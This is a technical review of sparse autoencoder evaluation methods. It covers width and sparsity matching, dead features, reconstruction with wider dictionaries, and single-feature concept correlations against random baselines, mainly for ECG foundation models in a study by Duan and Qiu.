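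Keeping *E* equal is reasonable because a space with more dimensions has room for more directions. Keeping *N* equal is also reasonable, because the models process the same images or ECGs and so could represent the same things, and because a dictionary with twice as many features has twice as many candidates for the best match with a concept. Theory can't settle which rule is better because nobody knows how many directions either model uses.

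The conflict has little effect on Colin and colleagues' main result, because they compare the four foundation models with ViT-B, which has the same activation size. It affects only what they report about ViT-S. A researcher can avoid the choice by training dictionaries for both models at expansion factors *E* = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For models with 384 and 768 coordinates, the two sets of dictionaries then share five widths, from 768 to 12,288, as well as all six expansion factors. The choice of rule doesn't matter if the models rank in the same order whether their dictionaries are matched by width or by expansion factor. If the order changes, the researcher should tell readers that the result depends on a convention.

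*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compares BiomedParse, a biomedical image model with 1,536 coordinates, with DINOv3, a general image model with 1,024, on slices of CT and MRI scans. The accompanying code, published by pwesp as *SAIL*, runs a grid search over the same families of nested dictionaries for both models and picks the best configuration for each model separately. Both selected configurations have widths of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, but the sparsity budgets at these four levels are 20, 40, 80 and 160 for BiomedParse and 5, 10, 20 and 40 for DINOv3.

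In one of Wesp and colleagues' headline results, a vision-language model was given the images that activate a feature and ranked five candidate descriptions, one of them true. It ranked the true description first for 170 of 250 DINOv3 features and 141 of 250 BiomedParse features. But DINOv3's SAE had a quarter of the active budget of BiomedParse's, and Wesp and colleagues link sparser codes to features that stand for a single concept, so the smaller budget may explain some of DINOv3's lead. They could have compared the two models at matched budgets, since the configuration with budgets 10, 20, 40 and 80 at the same widths ranked third for both.

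The broader claim that DINOv3's features are more specific seems better supported. The specificity score measures whether a feature's top images show the same organs and how few organs the feature covers. Across all 96 configurations, it ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3 and from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, so the two ranges barely overlap.

ECG-InterpBench avoids the conflict only because *d* = 768 in every layer that Duan and Qiu analyse. CARDIAC-FM has this width because they took its activations before the step where the released model projects its pooled output down to 512 dimensions. If they added a seventh model whose activations had 1,024 dimensions, they would have to choose a rule.

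### Is there a right number of active features?

Papers on SAEs usually present the active budget as a trade-off, in which fewer active features give a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct budget for the data, and that an SAE with any other budget learns wrong features.

A two-feature case from their proof shows the mechanism. Let **f**₁ and **f**₂ be perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. Of all inputs, 40% contain only **f**₁, 40% contain both and 20% contain neither. The SAE has two features but can activate only one of them per input.

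- With the correct directions, the SAE rebuilds the inputs that contain only **f**₁ perfectly. On inputs that contain both, it loses one direction, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.
- Now tilt the first direction to 0.6**f**₁ + 0.4**f**₂, rescaled to length 1. The error on inputs with only **f**₁ rises to 0.31, but the error on inputs with both falls to 0.08. The average is 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15.

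Training minimises the error, so it moves towards the tilted direction, which mixes two concepts. The same thing happened in a simulation with 50 features, about 11 of them active per input. When limited to 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by *R*² would reject the correct one.

When in doubt, it seems better to set *k* too high than too low. Many of the simulated features were still right with *k* at 18, but every feature was affected with *k* at 5. An SAE whose *k* started at 20 and fell to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose *k* rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

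In a matched block, a budget that is too low for one model would therefore make that model's features mix concepts and probably lower its accessibility. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a check that needs no concept labels, which is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\right|$$

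Here **w**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. When features mix shared concepts, their directions overlap more. In the two-feature case, *c*_dec is 0 for the correct directions and 0.55 for the tilted ones. In the simulation, *c*_dec was lowest at the true budget. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it began to rise steeply once the budget fell below roughly 200, also where small sets of features predicted labels best. But some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out budgets that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. The paper recommends this measure especially for fields without labelled benchmarks, such as biology.

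Duan and Qiu don't report this measure. Testing *k* = 24, 48, 96, 192 and 384 at *E* = 8 and the middle depth would take 90 SAEs for six models and three seeds, including the 18 they already have with *k* = 96. If the measure rose steeply just below 96 for one model and well below it for another, their matched budget would be barely enough for the first model and more than enough for the second.

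### Two ways to match sparsity across widths

When the dictionary grows, the researcher must also decide whether the budget grows with it. Duan and Qiu's main analysis keeps *k*/*d* at 1/8, which means *k* = 96 at every width. A second set of SAEs, at the middle depth only, keeps *k*/*N* at 1/64:

| *E* | *N* | *k* with fixed *k*/*d* | Share of features active | *k* with fixed *k*/*N* | Share of features active |
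|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 96 | 12.5% | 12 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 96 | 3.1% | 48 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 6,144 | 96 | 1.6% | 96 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 96 | 0.8% | 192 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 24,576 | 96 | 0.4% | 384 | 1.6% |

Neither a fixed *k* nor a fixed *k*/*N* is obviously correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated their simulation with only 25 SAE features for the 50 true ones. They reasoned that a narrow SAE should learn the 25 most frequent features, about 7.6 of which are active per input, and the SAEs with budgets near 7.6 did learn the cleanest features. A fixed *k* would have kept the budget at 11, and a fixed *k*/*N* would have cut it to 5.5. The right budget lay between the two, and where it lies in other data depends on how common the features that only the wider SAE learns are. Using both rules, as Duan and Qiu did, is a good way to bracket the right budget.

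They compared the order of the models under the two rules with Kendall's τ. Six models form 15 pairs, and without ties each pair that changes its order lowers τ by 2/15, or 0.133, from a maximum of 1. The median and the minimum are over the five widths:

| Score | Median τ | Pairs reversed | Minimum τ | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R*² | 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Accessibility | 0.73 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
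| Coverage | 0.87 | 1 | 0.47 | 4 |

The order of the models by reconstruction hardly depends on the rule, but their order by coverage does at one width. A τ of 0.47 is weak agreement for six models, because a random order would agree at least that well 14% of the time (98 of the 720 possible orders).

Sparsity may not be the main cause, though. The order of the models by coverage changes most at *E* = 16, where the two budgets differ by a factor of two, and less at *E* = 1, where they differ by a factor of eight. Retraining is another possible explanation. At *E* = 8 both sets use identical settings, so any difference comes from retraining, and Duan and Qiu report differences of up to 0.027. The top three models in coverage on PTB-XL are only 0.018 and 0.016 apart (CARDIAC-FM 0.806, ECG-FM 0.788, ECG-JEPA 0.772), so retraining alone could reverse a pair or two.

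### Equal width is not equal usable width

A dictionary's nominal width, *N*, includes its dead features. In the ECG study, the share of dead features grows so quickly with width that the largest dictionaries have far fewer live features than their widths suggest. This table averages over all six models, five depths and three seeds. The number of live features is *N* multiplied by the share that isn't dead.

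| *E* | *N* | Dead (PTB-XL) | Live features (PTB-XL) | *R*² (PTB-XL) | *R*² (MIMIC-IV-ECG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1.9% | 753 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 4.2% | 2,943 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 12.7% | 5,364 | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 33.8% | 8,135 | 0.947 | 0.971 |
| 32 | 24,576 | 60.4% | 9,732 | 0.948 | 0.970 |

Increasing *E* from 16 to 32 nominally adds 12,288 features, but in practice it adds about 1,600. Before testing, Duan and Qiu defined a sound SAE as one with an *R*² of at least 0.90 and fewer than 20% dead features. The average SAE at the two largest widths does not meet this standard.

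Some of these features might be rare instead of dead, but rarity is unlikely to explain most of them. The PTB-XL validation set has only 3,325 ECGs, so a feature for something that occurs once in 10,000 recordings would probably never activate there. But the dead share at *E* = 32 is even higher, at 63.6%, on the MIMIC-IV-ECG test set, which has 19,972 recordings. The training procedure might explain most of them, since Duan and Qiu don't mention using the auxiliary loss that other researchers use to revive dead features.

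Dead features harm the comparison mainly when their share differs between models. On PTB-XL, the average dead share is 13.7% for ECG-FM and 33.7% for HuBERT-ECG. If these shares held when both dictionaries had the same nominal width of *N* = 6,144, ECG-FM would have about 5,300 live features and HuBERT-ECG about 4,070. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the averages are 9.9% and 54.6%, which would leave ECG-FM with about twice as many live features at the same width.

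HuBERT-ECG nonetheless has the highest *R*² of the six models, so it doesn't seem to lack features. One possible reason is that its 768-dimensional activations vary mainly along a few directions. A budget of 96 would then be more generous for HuBERT-ECG than for the other models, and many of its features would have nothing left to represent. Counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of each model's variance would test this in minutes, without training any SAEs.

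It is better to keep the nominal dictionary widths equal, train with the auxiliary loss, and report the number of live features next to *N*. Widening HuBERT-ECG's dictionary until the live feature counts match would probably add mostly dead features. It would also make the width depend on the results, which is the problem that matching was supposed to remove.

### Why did wider dictionaries reconstruct worse?

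The fall in *R*² on PTB-XL, from 0.968 to 0.948, is surprising because a wider dictionary with the same *k* can always do at least as well as a narrower one on its training data. If the 768 features of the best narrow SAE were copied into the wide one, and the remaining features had encoder biases so low that they never activated, the wide SAE would produce the same output with the same number of active features. This solution contains thousands of dead features, so dead features alone cannot explain the fall.

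So either training failed to find a solution that good, or it found one that works on the training ECGs and not on new patients. Each explanation has a plausible cause in the study:

- Every SAE trained for 8,000 steps with 256 activations per step, whatever its width. With *k* = 96 this gives about 197 million feature activations in total, or 256,000 per feature at *N* = 768 but only 8,000 per feature at *N* = 24,576. Features in wide dictionaries get far less practice.
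- The training set has 15,149 ECGs. At *E* = 32 there are more features than recordings, so an SAE could in principle memorise each training activation as a feature of its own.

The shortage of data is this severe only if each ECG gives one activation vector. Duan and Qiu never state this outright, and they describe the activations of ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG as token states, which could mean many vectors per recording. But they report sparsity per record and match each concept value to an SAE code by ECG identifier, which implies one vector per ECG. If some models did contribute many vectors per ECG, their SAEs had much more training data than the others, and the blocks were not fully matched.

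The repeat on MIMIC-IV-ECG helps to separate the explanations. It used the same widths, budget and number of steps, but 70,260 training recordings, and *R*² fell by only 0.003. If 8,000 steps were too few for a wide dictionary, *R*² should have fallen about as much as it did on PTB-XL. A shortage of data is a better explanation, because 8,000 steps pass over the PTB-XL training set about 135 times and the MIMIC-IV-ECG training set about 29 times, which gives the dictionary far more opportunity to memorise PTB-XL.

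Still, simply having more features than recordings can't explain the fall in *R*². Three-quarters of the fall happens between *E* = 1 and *E* = 4, where there are still about five recordings per feature. *R*² barely changes from *E* = 8 to *E* = 32, where the features come to outnumber the recordings. The two databases also differ in more than size, since half of the models saw MIMIC-IV-ECG during pretraining.

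With enough data and training, a wider dictionary can reconstruct a language model's activations more accurately. Leask and colleagues trained each GPT-2 SAE on 300 million activations for about 73,000 steps. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 24,576 features, the squared error fell from 1.89 to 1.33, while the number of active features stayed almost the same (42.4 and 42.9). The larger dictionary had about 12,000 training activations per feature, compared with three on MIMIC-IV-ECG and fewer than one on PTB-XL. The flat *R*² on MIMIC-IV-ECG is therefore not very reassuring, because it should probably have risen with width.

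More data doesn't guarantee an improvement, either. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B activations from ten billion tokens of text. On attention-layer outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently than the smaller one with the same number of active features. In one early layer it also reconstructed unusually little of the variance. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as causes but test neither, and training difficulties would explain the result just as well.

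Duan and Qiu could settle much of this with their existing SAEs by reporting *R*² on the training ECGs. If training *R*² rises with width while validation *R*² falls, the SAEs are memorising the training data. If both fall, the SAEs need more training steps or a different learning rate. Training a few SAEs on 15,149 randomly chosen MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings would separate the effect of the database's size from that of its contents.

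Equal training steps don't guarantee that every model's SAE is equally close to its optimum. Duan and Qiu standardise the activations before training, which at least stops large activations from changing the effective learning rate. A simple test is to double the steps for one matched block and see whether any model gains more than the others. Models can also differ in how much data they give their SAEs. In the vision study by Colin and colleagues, DINOv2 cuts each image into 256 patches and the other models cut it into 196, so one pass over the same images gives DINOv2's SAE 31% more activations. This hardly matters with roughly 250 million or more activations per pass, but it might with 15,149 ECGs. The amount of training and data also affects whether features reappear with another seed.

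### One number from five widths

Five widths give five scores per model, and a ranking needs one. Duan and Qiu average the curve on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the width counts the same:

$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{5}\int_{0}^{5} m(2^{t})\,dt$$

Here *m*(*E*) is the score at expansion factor *E*, and *t* is the base-2 logarithm of *E*, which runs from 0 to 5. Since only five points are available, they join them with straight lines and take the area underneath (the trapezoid rule). The points lie at *t* = 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with gaps of 2, 1, 1 and 1. Each point's weight is half the sum of the gaps next to it, divided by the total length of 5:

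| *E* | Half the neighbouring gaps | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 0.2 |
| 16 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.1 |

For the *R*² values on PTB-XL, this gives 0.2 × 0.968 + 0.3 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.949 + 0.2 × 0.947 + 0.1 × 0.948 ≈ 0.954. A plain mean gives 0.953, so the averaging method hardly matters when the curve is flat. It matters a lot for a steep curve like that of the dead shares, which average 17% with these weights, 23% with a plain mean and 32% with the trapezoid rule on *E* instead of its logarithm.

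A logarithmic scale is a sensible choice for a grid of doublings, but it gives *E* = 4 three times the weight of *E* = 32, partly because the grid has no point at *E* = 2. Adding that point would change the weights to 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The present grid happens to put half of the weight on the two narrowest dictionaries, which helps because they also have the fewest dead features.

In the comparison of sparsity rules, fixing *k*/*N* gives a weighted average budget of 113, higher than the constant 96, but the averaged *R*² is lower for every model, by 0.012 to 0.042. The narrow dictionaries evidently lose more from their smaller budgets (12 and 48) than the wide ones gain from their larger ones (192 and 384).

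An average across widths is useful for ranking models only if their order is similar at each width. Duan and Qiu compared the rankings for all ten pairs of widths. For *R*², the order of the six models is identical at every width (τ = 1.00). For accessibility, the median and minimum τ are both 0.73, so the rankings at two widths typically differ in the order of two of the 15 model pairs, and never more. For coverage, the median is also 0.73, but the minimum is 0.60, which means the rankings differ on at most three model pairs.

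The reversals probably involve models that are nearly tied. HuBERT-ECG leads CSFM on the averaged accessibility score (0.272 to 0.266), but CSFM leads at *E* = 8 (0.266 to 0.265). ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM both average 0.331. ECG-JEPA leads by 0.021 at *E* = 8 and by 0.020 on the average, so its first place doesn't depend on the weights used in the average. For a reader who plans to use one width, the scores at that width are still more relevant than the average, which combines results from different dictionaries.

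## Measuring whether one feature exposes a concept

Once the layers, inputs and SAE settings match across models, a researcher can measure how closely a single feature tracks a concept cardiologists use, such as heart rate. The correlation they find depends on how they pick the feature, and they can only interpret it relative to the baseline they choose.

### The procedure

Accessibility and coverage both rest on one feature per concept, chosen on training data and scored on other patients. Duan and Qiu first standardise every concept value with the training set's mean and standard deviation, and a missing value becomes the training mean. They choose the features on a fixed subset of 4,096 training recordings and score them on the 3,325 test recordings. In symbols, for concept *c* and feature *j*,

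$$j_c^* = \arg\max_j |r_{jc}^{\text{train}}|, \qquad \text{accessibility} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{c}|r_{j_c^*c}^{\text{test}}|, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{49}\,\#\{c : |r_{j_c^*c}^{\text{test}}| \ge 0.20\}$$

Suppose that on the training subset, feature 12 has a correlation of 0.41 with QRS duration and feature 40 has a correlation of −0.44. The researcher selects feature 40 because its correlation is larger in absolute value, and keeps that choice for the test patients. If feature 40 then has a correlation of −0.39 on the test patients and feature 12 has one of 0.42, the score is still 0.39.

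Some choices in this procedure change the level of the scores without favoring any model. For example, filling gaps with the mean weakens every correlation. If a share *u* of a concept's values is missing at random, its correlations are multiplied by √(1 − *u*), so a concept with 19% of values missing scores a tenth lower. Nearly half of the recordings in the MIMIC-IV-ECG repeat lack complete measurements. If the repeat also filled gaps with the mean, and a given measurement was missing from every incomplete recording, that measurement's correlations would shrink by about a quarter.

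The concept list also counts some properties twice. For ECG-JEPA, ventricular rate and the mean RR interval are both among the most accessible concepts, but the RR interval is the time between beats, or 60 seconds divided by the rate. Representing heart rate well therefore raises a model's average through at least two concepts.

### Why choosing and scoring need different patients

A dictionary of pure noise would still contain a "best" feature for every concept. Over *n* recordings, the correlation between two unrelated quantities scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The largest of *N* such correlations is therefore approximately

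$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

For *n* = 4,096, this is 0.057 with 768 features and 0.070 with 24,576. So if researchers chose and scored features on the same 4,096 recordings, a wider dictionary would have a small advantage even if it had learned nothing. (Dead features can't win, so the widest PTB-XL dictionaries, with about 9,700 live features, would be nearer 0.067.)

The bias is modest here because the subset is large. With 200 recordings, a realistic number for a rare disease, the chance maximum would be 0.26 for the narrow dictionary and 0.32 for the wide one. Pure noise would then "cover" nearly every concept. For the wide dictionary, the chance maximum falls below 0.20 only with more than about 500 recordings.

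The formula assumes well-behaved data, and sparse features can produce larger chance correlations than it predicts. A feature that is active on a single recording has a correlation of roughly *z*/√*n* with a concept, where *z* is the concept's standardised value for that recording. If a measurement error puts one QRS duration ten standard deviations from the mean, a feature active only on that ECG reaches a correlation of 10/64 = 0.16. Wide dictionaries have more rare features, so it is more likely that one of them is active only on an outlier.

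Scoring on new patients removes this inflation. An unrelated feature has an average absolute correlation of about 0.014 on 3,325 test recordings, however many features it was chosen from in training. But having many directions to choose from is still an advantage. Heart rate affects the activations, so some of a large number of arbitrary directions will correlate with it in new patients too. Only a comparison with a random dictionary can show how much of a score comes from this advantage.

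### How much does a correlation of 0.20 show?

A feature that has a correlation of 0.20 with a concept explains only 4% of its variance, which is very little in practice. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute across patients, predicting it from such a feature gives a typical error of 14.7 beats per minute, compared with 15 without it.

Passing the threshold is also weak evidence that the concept sits in one place. Suppose that a concept is an equal mixture of *m* independent features, each with variance 1:

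$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{corr}(c, f_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 25 features, each has a correlation of exactly 0.20 with the concept, so the concept counts as covered even though no feature explains more than 4% of its variance.

The threshold is just as lenient for concepts that are either present or absent. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 ECGs have a wide QRS complex. A feature that is active on only ten of those 200, and on no others, has a correlation of 0.201, so it passes even though it misses 95% of the cases.

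Real features can have similar gaps. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten texts similar to several that activate a feature, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that also activated it. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts were mostly good imitations. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the non-activating ones indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider.

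Someone who looks only at a feature's strongest examples would never notice such misses. A correlation over all test patients does fall when a feature misses cases, which is an advantage of mean |*r*|. Coverage throws most of that information away. This table shows what stricter thresholds would do to ECG-JEPA:

| Threshold | Share of variance | Most equal features that still pass | ECG-JEPA concepts that pass (of 49) |
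|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 25 | about 38 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 6 | 26 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 2 | 4 |

The first count averages coverage over all the model's SAEs, while the others count concepts by their average correlation, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Duan and Qiu present 0.20 as a descriptive operating point and decline to call any value strong alignment, which is fair. But a reader who sees "coverage 0.77" may well think that 38 features each represent a clinical measurement, when only four concepts have a feature that explains a third of their variance. Publishing coverage at several thresholds would prevent this misreading and wouldn't require new SAEs.

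### From the whole activation down to one feature

A low single-feature score can mean that a model barely represents a concept or that it does so in a distributed way. To tell these apart, Duan and Qiu read the same concepts out of the same layers in seven ways, at *E* = 8 (6,144 features with a budget of 96). Four use ridge regression, a linear probe that keeps its weights small to limit overfitting. One takes all 768 native coordinates as input, one takes all SAE features, and the other two take only the 16 or four SAE features that rank highest on training data. The remaining three readouts fit nothing and each use a single feature or coordinate: the best native coordinate, the best SAE feature or the best random feature.

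The random features come from a dictionary that never trains. It projects the activations onto 6,144 random directions and then applies the same selection rule as the real SAE, so it has the same width and sparsity. The scores average 20 such dictionaries. All values are mean |*r*| on test patients, over 49 concepts and five depths:

| Model | Ridge, all coordinates | Ridge, all SAE features | Ridge, top 16 | Ridge, top 4 | One native coordinate | One SAE feature | One random feature |
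|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.677 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.410 | 0.341 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.513 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.535 | 0.430 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.412 | 0.340 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.615 | 0.474 | 0.391 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

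All six models represent the concepts fairly well, but none captures the typical concept in a single SAE feature. The best single feature reaches only 40% to 47% of the correlation achieved with the full activation. Even 16 features fall well short of the full dictionary. ECG-JEPA has the most concentrated code, since its top 16 features reach 74% of its full-activation score, compared with 62% to 67% for the other models.

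The loss between the first two columns is harder to interpret. Some of it must come from information that the SAE discards, but some may come from using the same ridge penalty for 768 inputs and 6,144, since a penalty that suits one may not suit the other. The paper also has a small inconsistency that doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. In the text, the full SAE retains 79.9% to 87.4% of the ridge score, but dividing the table's columns gives about 82% to 89%. The text's figures may be averages of ratios over separate depths or concepts, which would be lower if weakly represented concepts lose the most.

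### Why does a native coordinate beat the best SAE feature?

In every model, the best of 768 native coordinates tracks a concept more closely, on average, than the best of 6,144 SAE features. The gap is largest for ECG-JEPA (0.421 against 0.342) and smallest for CSFM (0.301 against 0.266). This is a problem for the method, because people usually train SAEs on the assumption that single coordinates are hard to interpret.

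Part of the cause may be the shape of SAE features. A native coordinate can go up and down with heart rate across its whole range. An SAE feature can't be negative, so it can only follow one side. If *z* is a quantity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the one-sided feature max(0, *z*) has the following correlation with it:

$$\text{corr}\big(z, \max(0,z)\big) = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)}} \approx 0.86$$

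So an SAE feature that pointed in exactly the right direction would still lose about 14% of the correlation. Multiplying each model's native score by 0.86 gives a value within about 0.02 of its SAE score. The close match may be a coincidence, though, because sparsity should cost much more than one-sidedness alone. If a feature equals *z* above some threshold and zero below it, its correlation with *z* depends on how often it is active:

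| Share of inputs on which the feature is active | Correlation with *z* |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.77 |
| 12.5% (average at *E* = 1) | 0.64 |
| 1.6% (average at *E* = 8) | 0.32 |
| 0.4% (average at *E* = 32) | 0.19 |

In the widest dictionaries, a feature with average activity could not pass the 0.20 threshold for a Gaussian concept. But accessibility on MIMIC-IV-ECG stays near 0.28 at that width, so the selected features must be active far more often than most. The score therefore favors dense features for continuous measurements, while the SAE's training encourages sparse ones.

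The argument doesn't apply to concepts that are either present or absent, such as a P wave, because a one-sided feature can match them perfectly and a continuously varying coordinate can't. This may help explain why language models show the opposite pattern. Karvonen and colleagues found that every SAE they tested clearly outperformed probes on single native coordinates, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their concepts are categories, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, while most of the ECG concepts are measurements. Their SAEs were also trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 15,149 recordings for the PTB-XL SAEs.

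Duan and Qiu could test the explanation without training anything by correlating each concept with the feature's value before the SAE sets negative and unselected values to zero. If the gap to the native coordinates closes, the SAE found good directions and the zeroing lowered their correlations with the concepts. If the gap remains, the SAE's directions are worse than the native coordinates.

It would also help to know whether native coordinates are special in these models or whether any dense readout would do as well. The random features can't settle this because, like SAE features, they are one-sided and sparse. Scoring 768 random directions without zeroing any values would settle it. Four SAE features together beat one native coordinate in every model, though only narrowly for ECG-JEPA (0.430 against 0.421). A fairer comparison would use a ridge on the four best native coordinates, but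 none is reported.

For now, a reader who only wants one number that tracks heart rate in one of these models should use a native coordinate instead of an SAE feature.

### What a random dictionary already finds

The random features reach 71% to 87% of the trained SAE's score. They do so well because a concept that affects many coordinates will show up in almost any direction. If a concept accounts for a small share *s* of the activations' total variance, and the rest of the variance spreads over many directions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about √*s* with it. The best of *N* random directions has about

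$$r_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{2\,s\ln N}$$

For a concept with 1% of the variance and *N* = 6,144, this correlation is 0.42 before one-sidedness and sparsity reduce it. The formula is the one for sampling noise with *s* in place of 1/*n*. More recordings reduce sampling noise but not this correlation, because it is real and holds for new patients.

Subtracting the random score shows how much the SAE's training added. The six models, ordered by that margin, look like this:

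| Model | One SAE feature (rank) | Margin over random | SAE coverage | Random coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.320 (3) | 0.088 | 0.796 | 0.591 |
| ECG-FM | 0.321 (2) | 0.078 | 0.778 | 0.634 |
| CSFM | 0.266 (5) | 0.076 | 0.661 | 0.480 |
| ST-MEM | 0.311 (4) | 0.066 | 0.714 | 0.572 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.342 (1) | 0.052 | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.265 (6) | 0.034 | 0.654 | 0.562 |

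Subtracting the random score moves ECG-JEPA from first to fifth and puts CARDIAC-FM first. The top three differ by only 0.012, so their order isn't secure. ECG-JEPA's fall is more robust, because it also ranks fifth if we divide by the random score instead, or express the margin as a share of the distance between the random score and the full-activation ridge. Its margin on coverage is the smallest of all, at 0.061.

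The leniency of the 0.20 threshold is also clearest in the last column, where dictionaries that learned nothing cover between 48% and 70% of the concepts.

Training helps in every model. Duan and Qiu report that the SAE feature beats the random average in 78.8% to 87.8% of the combinations of concept and depth, depending on the model. But they present the margins as a range rather than ranking the models by them, so a reader could easily miss that ranking by margin puts a different model first.

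Neither ranking is wrong, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Score | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| How much information about the concepts can a linear probe recover? | Ridge on all coordinates | ECG-FM, with CARDIAC-FM almost level |
| How closely can one number follow a concept without an SAE? | Best native coordinate | ECG-JEPA |
| How closely will one feature follow a concept for someone who uses this SAE? | Best SAE feature | ECG-JEPA |
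| How much did SAE training add to what random directions offer? | Margin over random | CARDIAC-FM |

Using the margin to compare models' accessibility is a mistake, because it penalises a model for being easy to read. ECG-JEPA's random score, which the margin subtracts, is high probably because the clinical concepts account for more of its activations' variance. That is a property of the model, and arguably a desirable one. The margin is the right score for a claim about SAEs, such as the claim that they uncovered clinical structure that was otherwise hidden. Someone choosing a model to inspect should look at the unadjusted score, with the random score next to it.

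### Random dictionaries in other fields

In language models, trained SAEs have an even smaller lead on some common scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one part could not learn freely:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
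- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide what activates a feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

In Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison, the best of these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability (how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description) and 0.69 against 0.72 on the accuracy of a probe on one feature. They conclude that high scores on such tests don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In their separate experiment on synthetic data, most SAE designs reconstructed the data well but missed most of the true features.

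The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs in one layer of Gemma-2-2B are less bleak than the headline:

| SAE | Explained variance | One-feature probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing measures whether changing feature values changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts. The best baseline differs by metric, and none comes close to full training on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest to full training on probing but is the worst baseline at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing but scores 0.06 lower on probing.

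Some of the baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, so a soft-frozen feature has considerable room to learn. A stricter limit of 0.95 limits that component to 0.31, and the editing score falls to 0.681. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder normally, and a probe reads only the encoder's output, so the baseline's good probing score shows little about random features.

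The frozen encoder is most similar to the random dictionary in the ECG study, because random weights determine when its features activate. On the probing task, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, the frozen encoder's improvement over guessing is 62% of the trained SAE's. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Random activation patterns are thus clearly worse than learned ones, though still far better than guessing on the probing task.

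Statistical tests also support this. With three seeds per SAE, fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the frozen versions in 21 of 30 probing comparisons. Three seeds may have been too few to detect a difference in the other nine. Despite these objections, Korznikov and colleagues' practical lesson still holds, because a single-feature score is hard to interpret without a random baseline of equal width. They attribute part of the probing score to dictionary size, since some of tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance, and the ECG results show the same effect with 6,144 features. They call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

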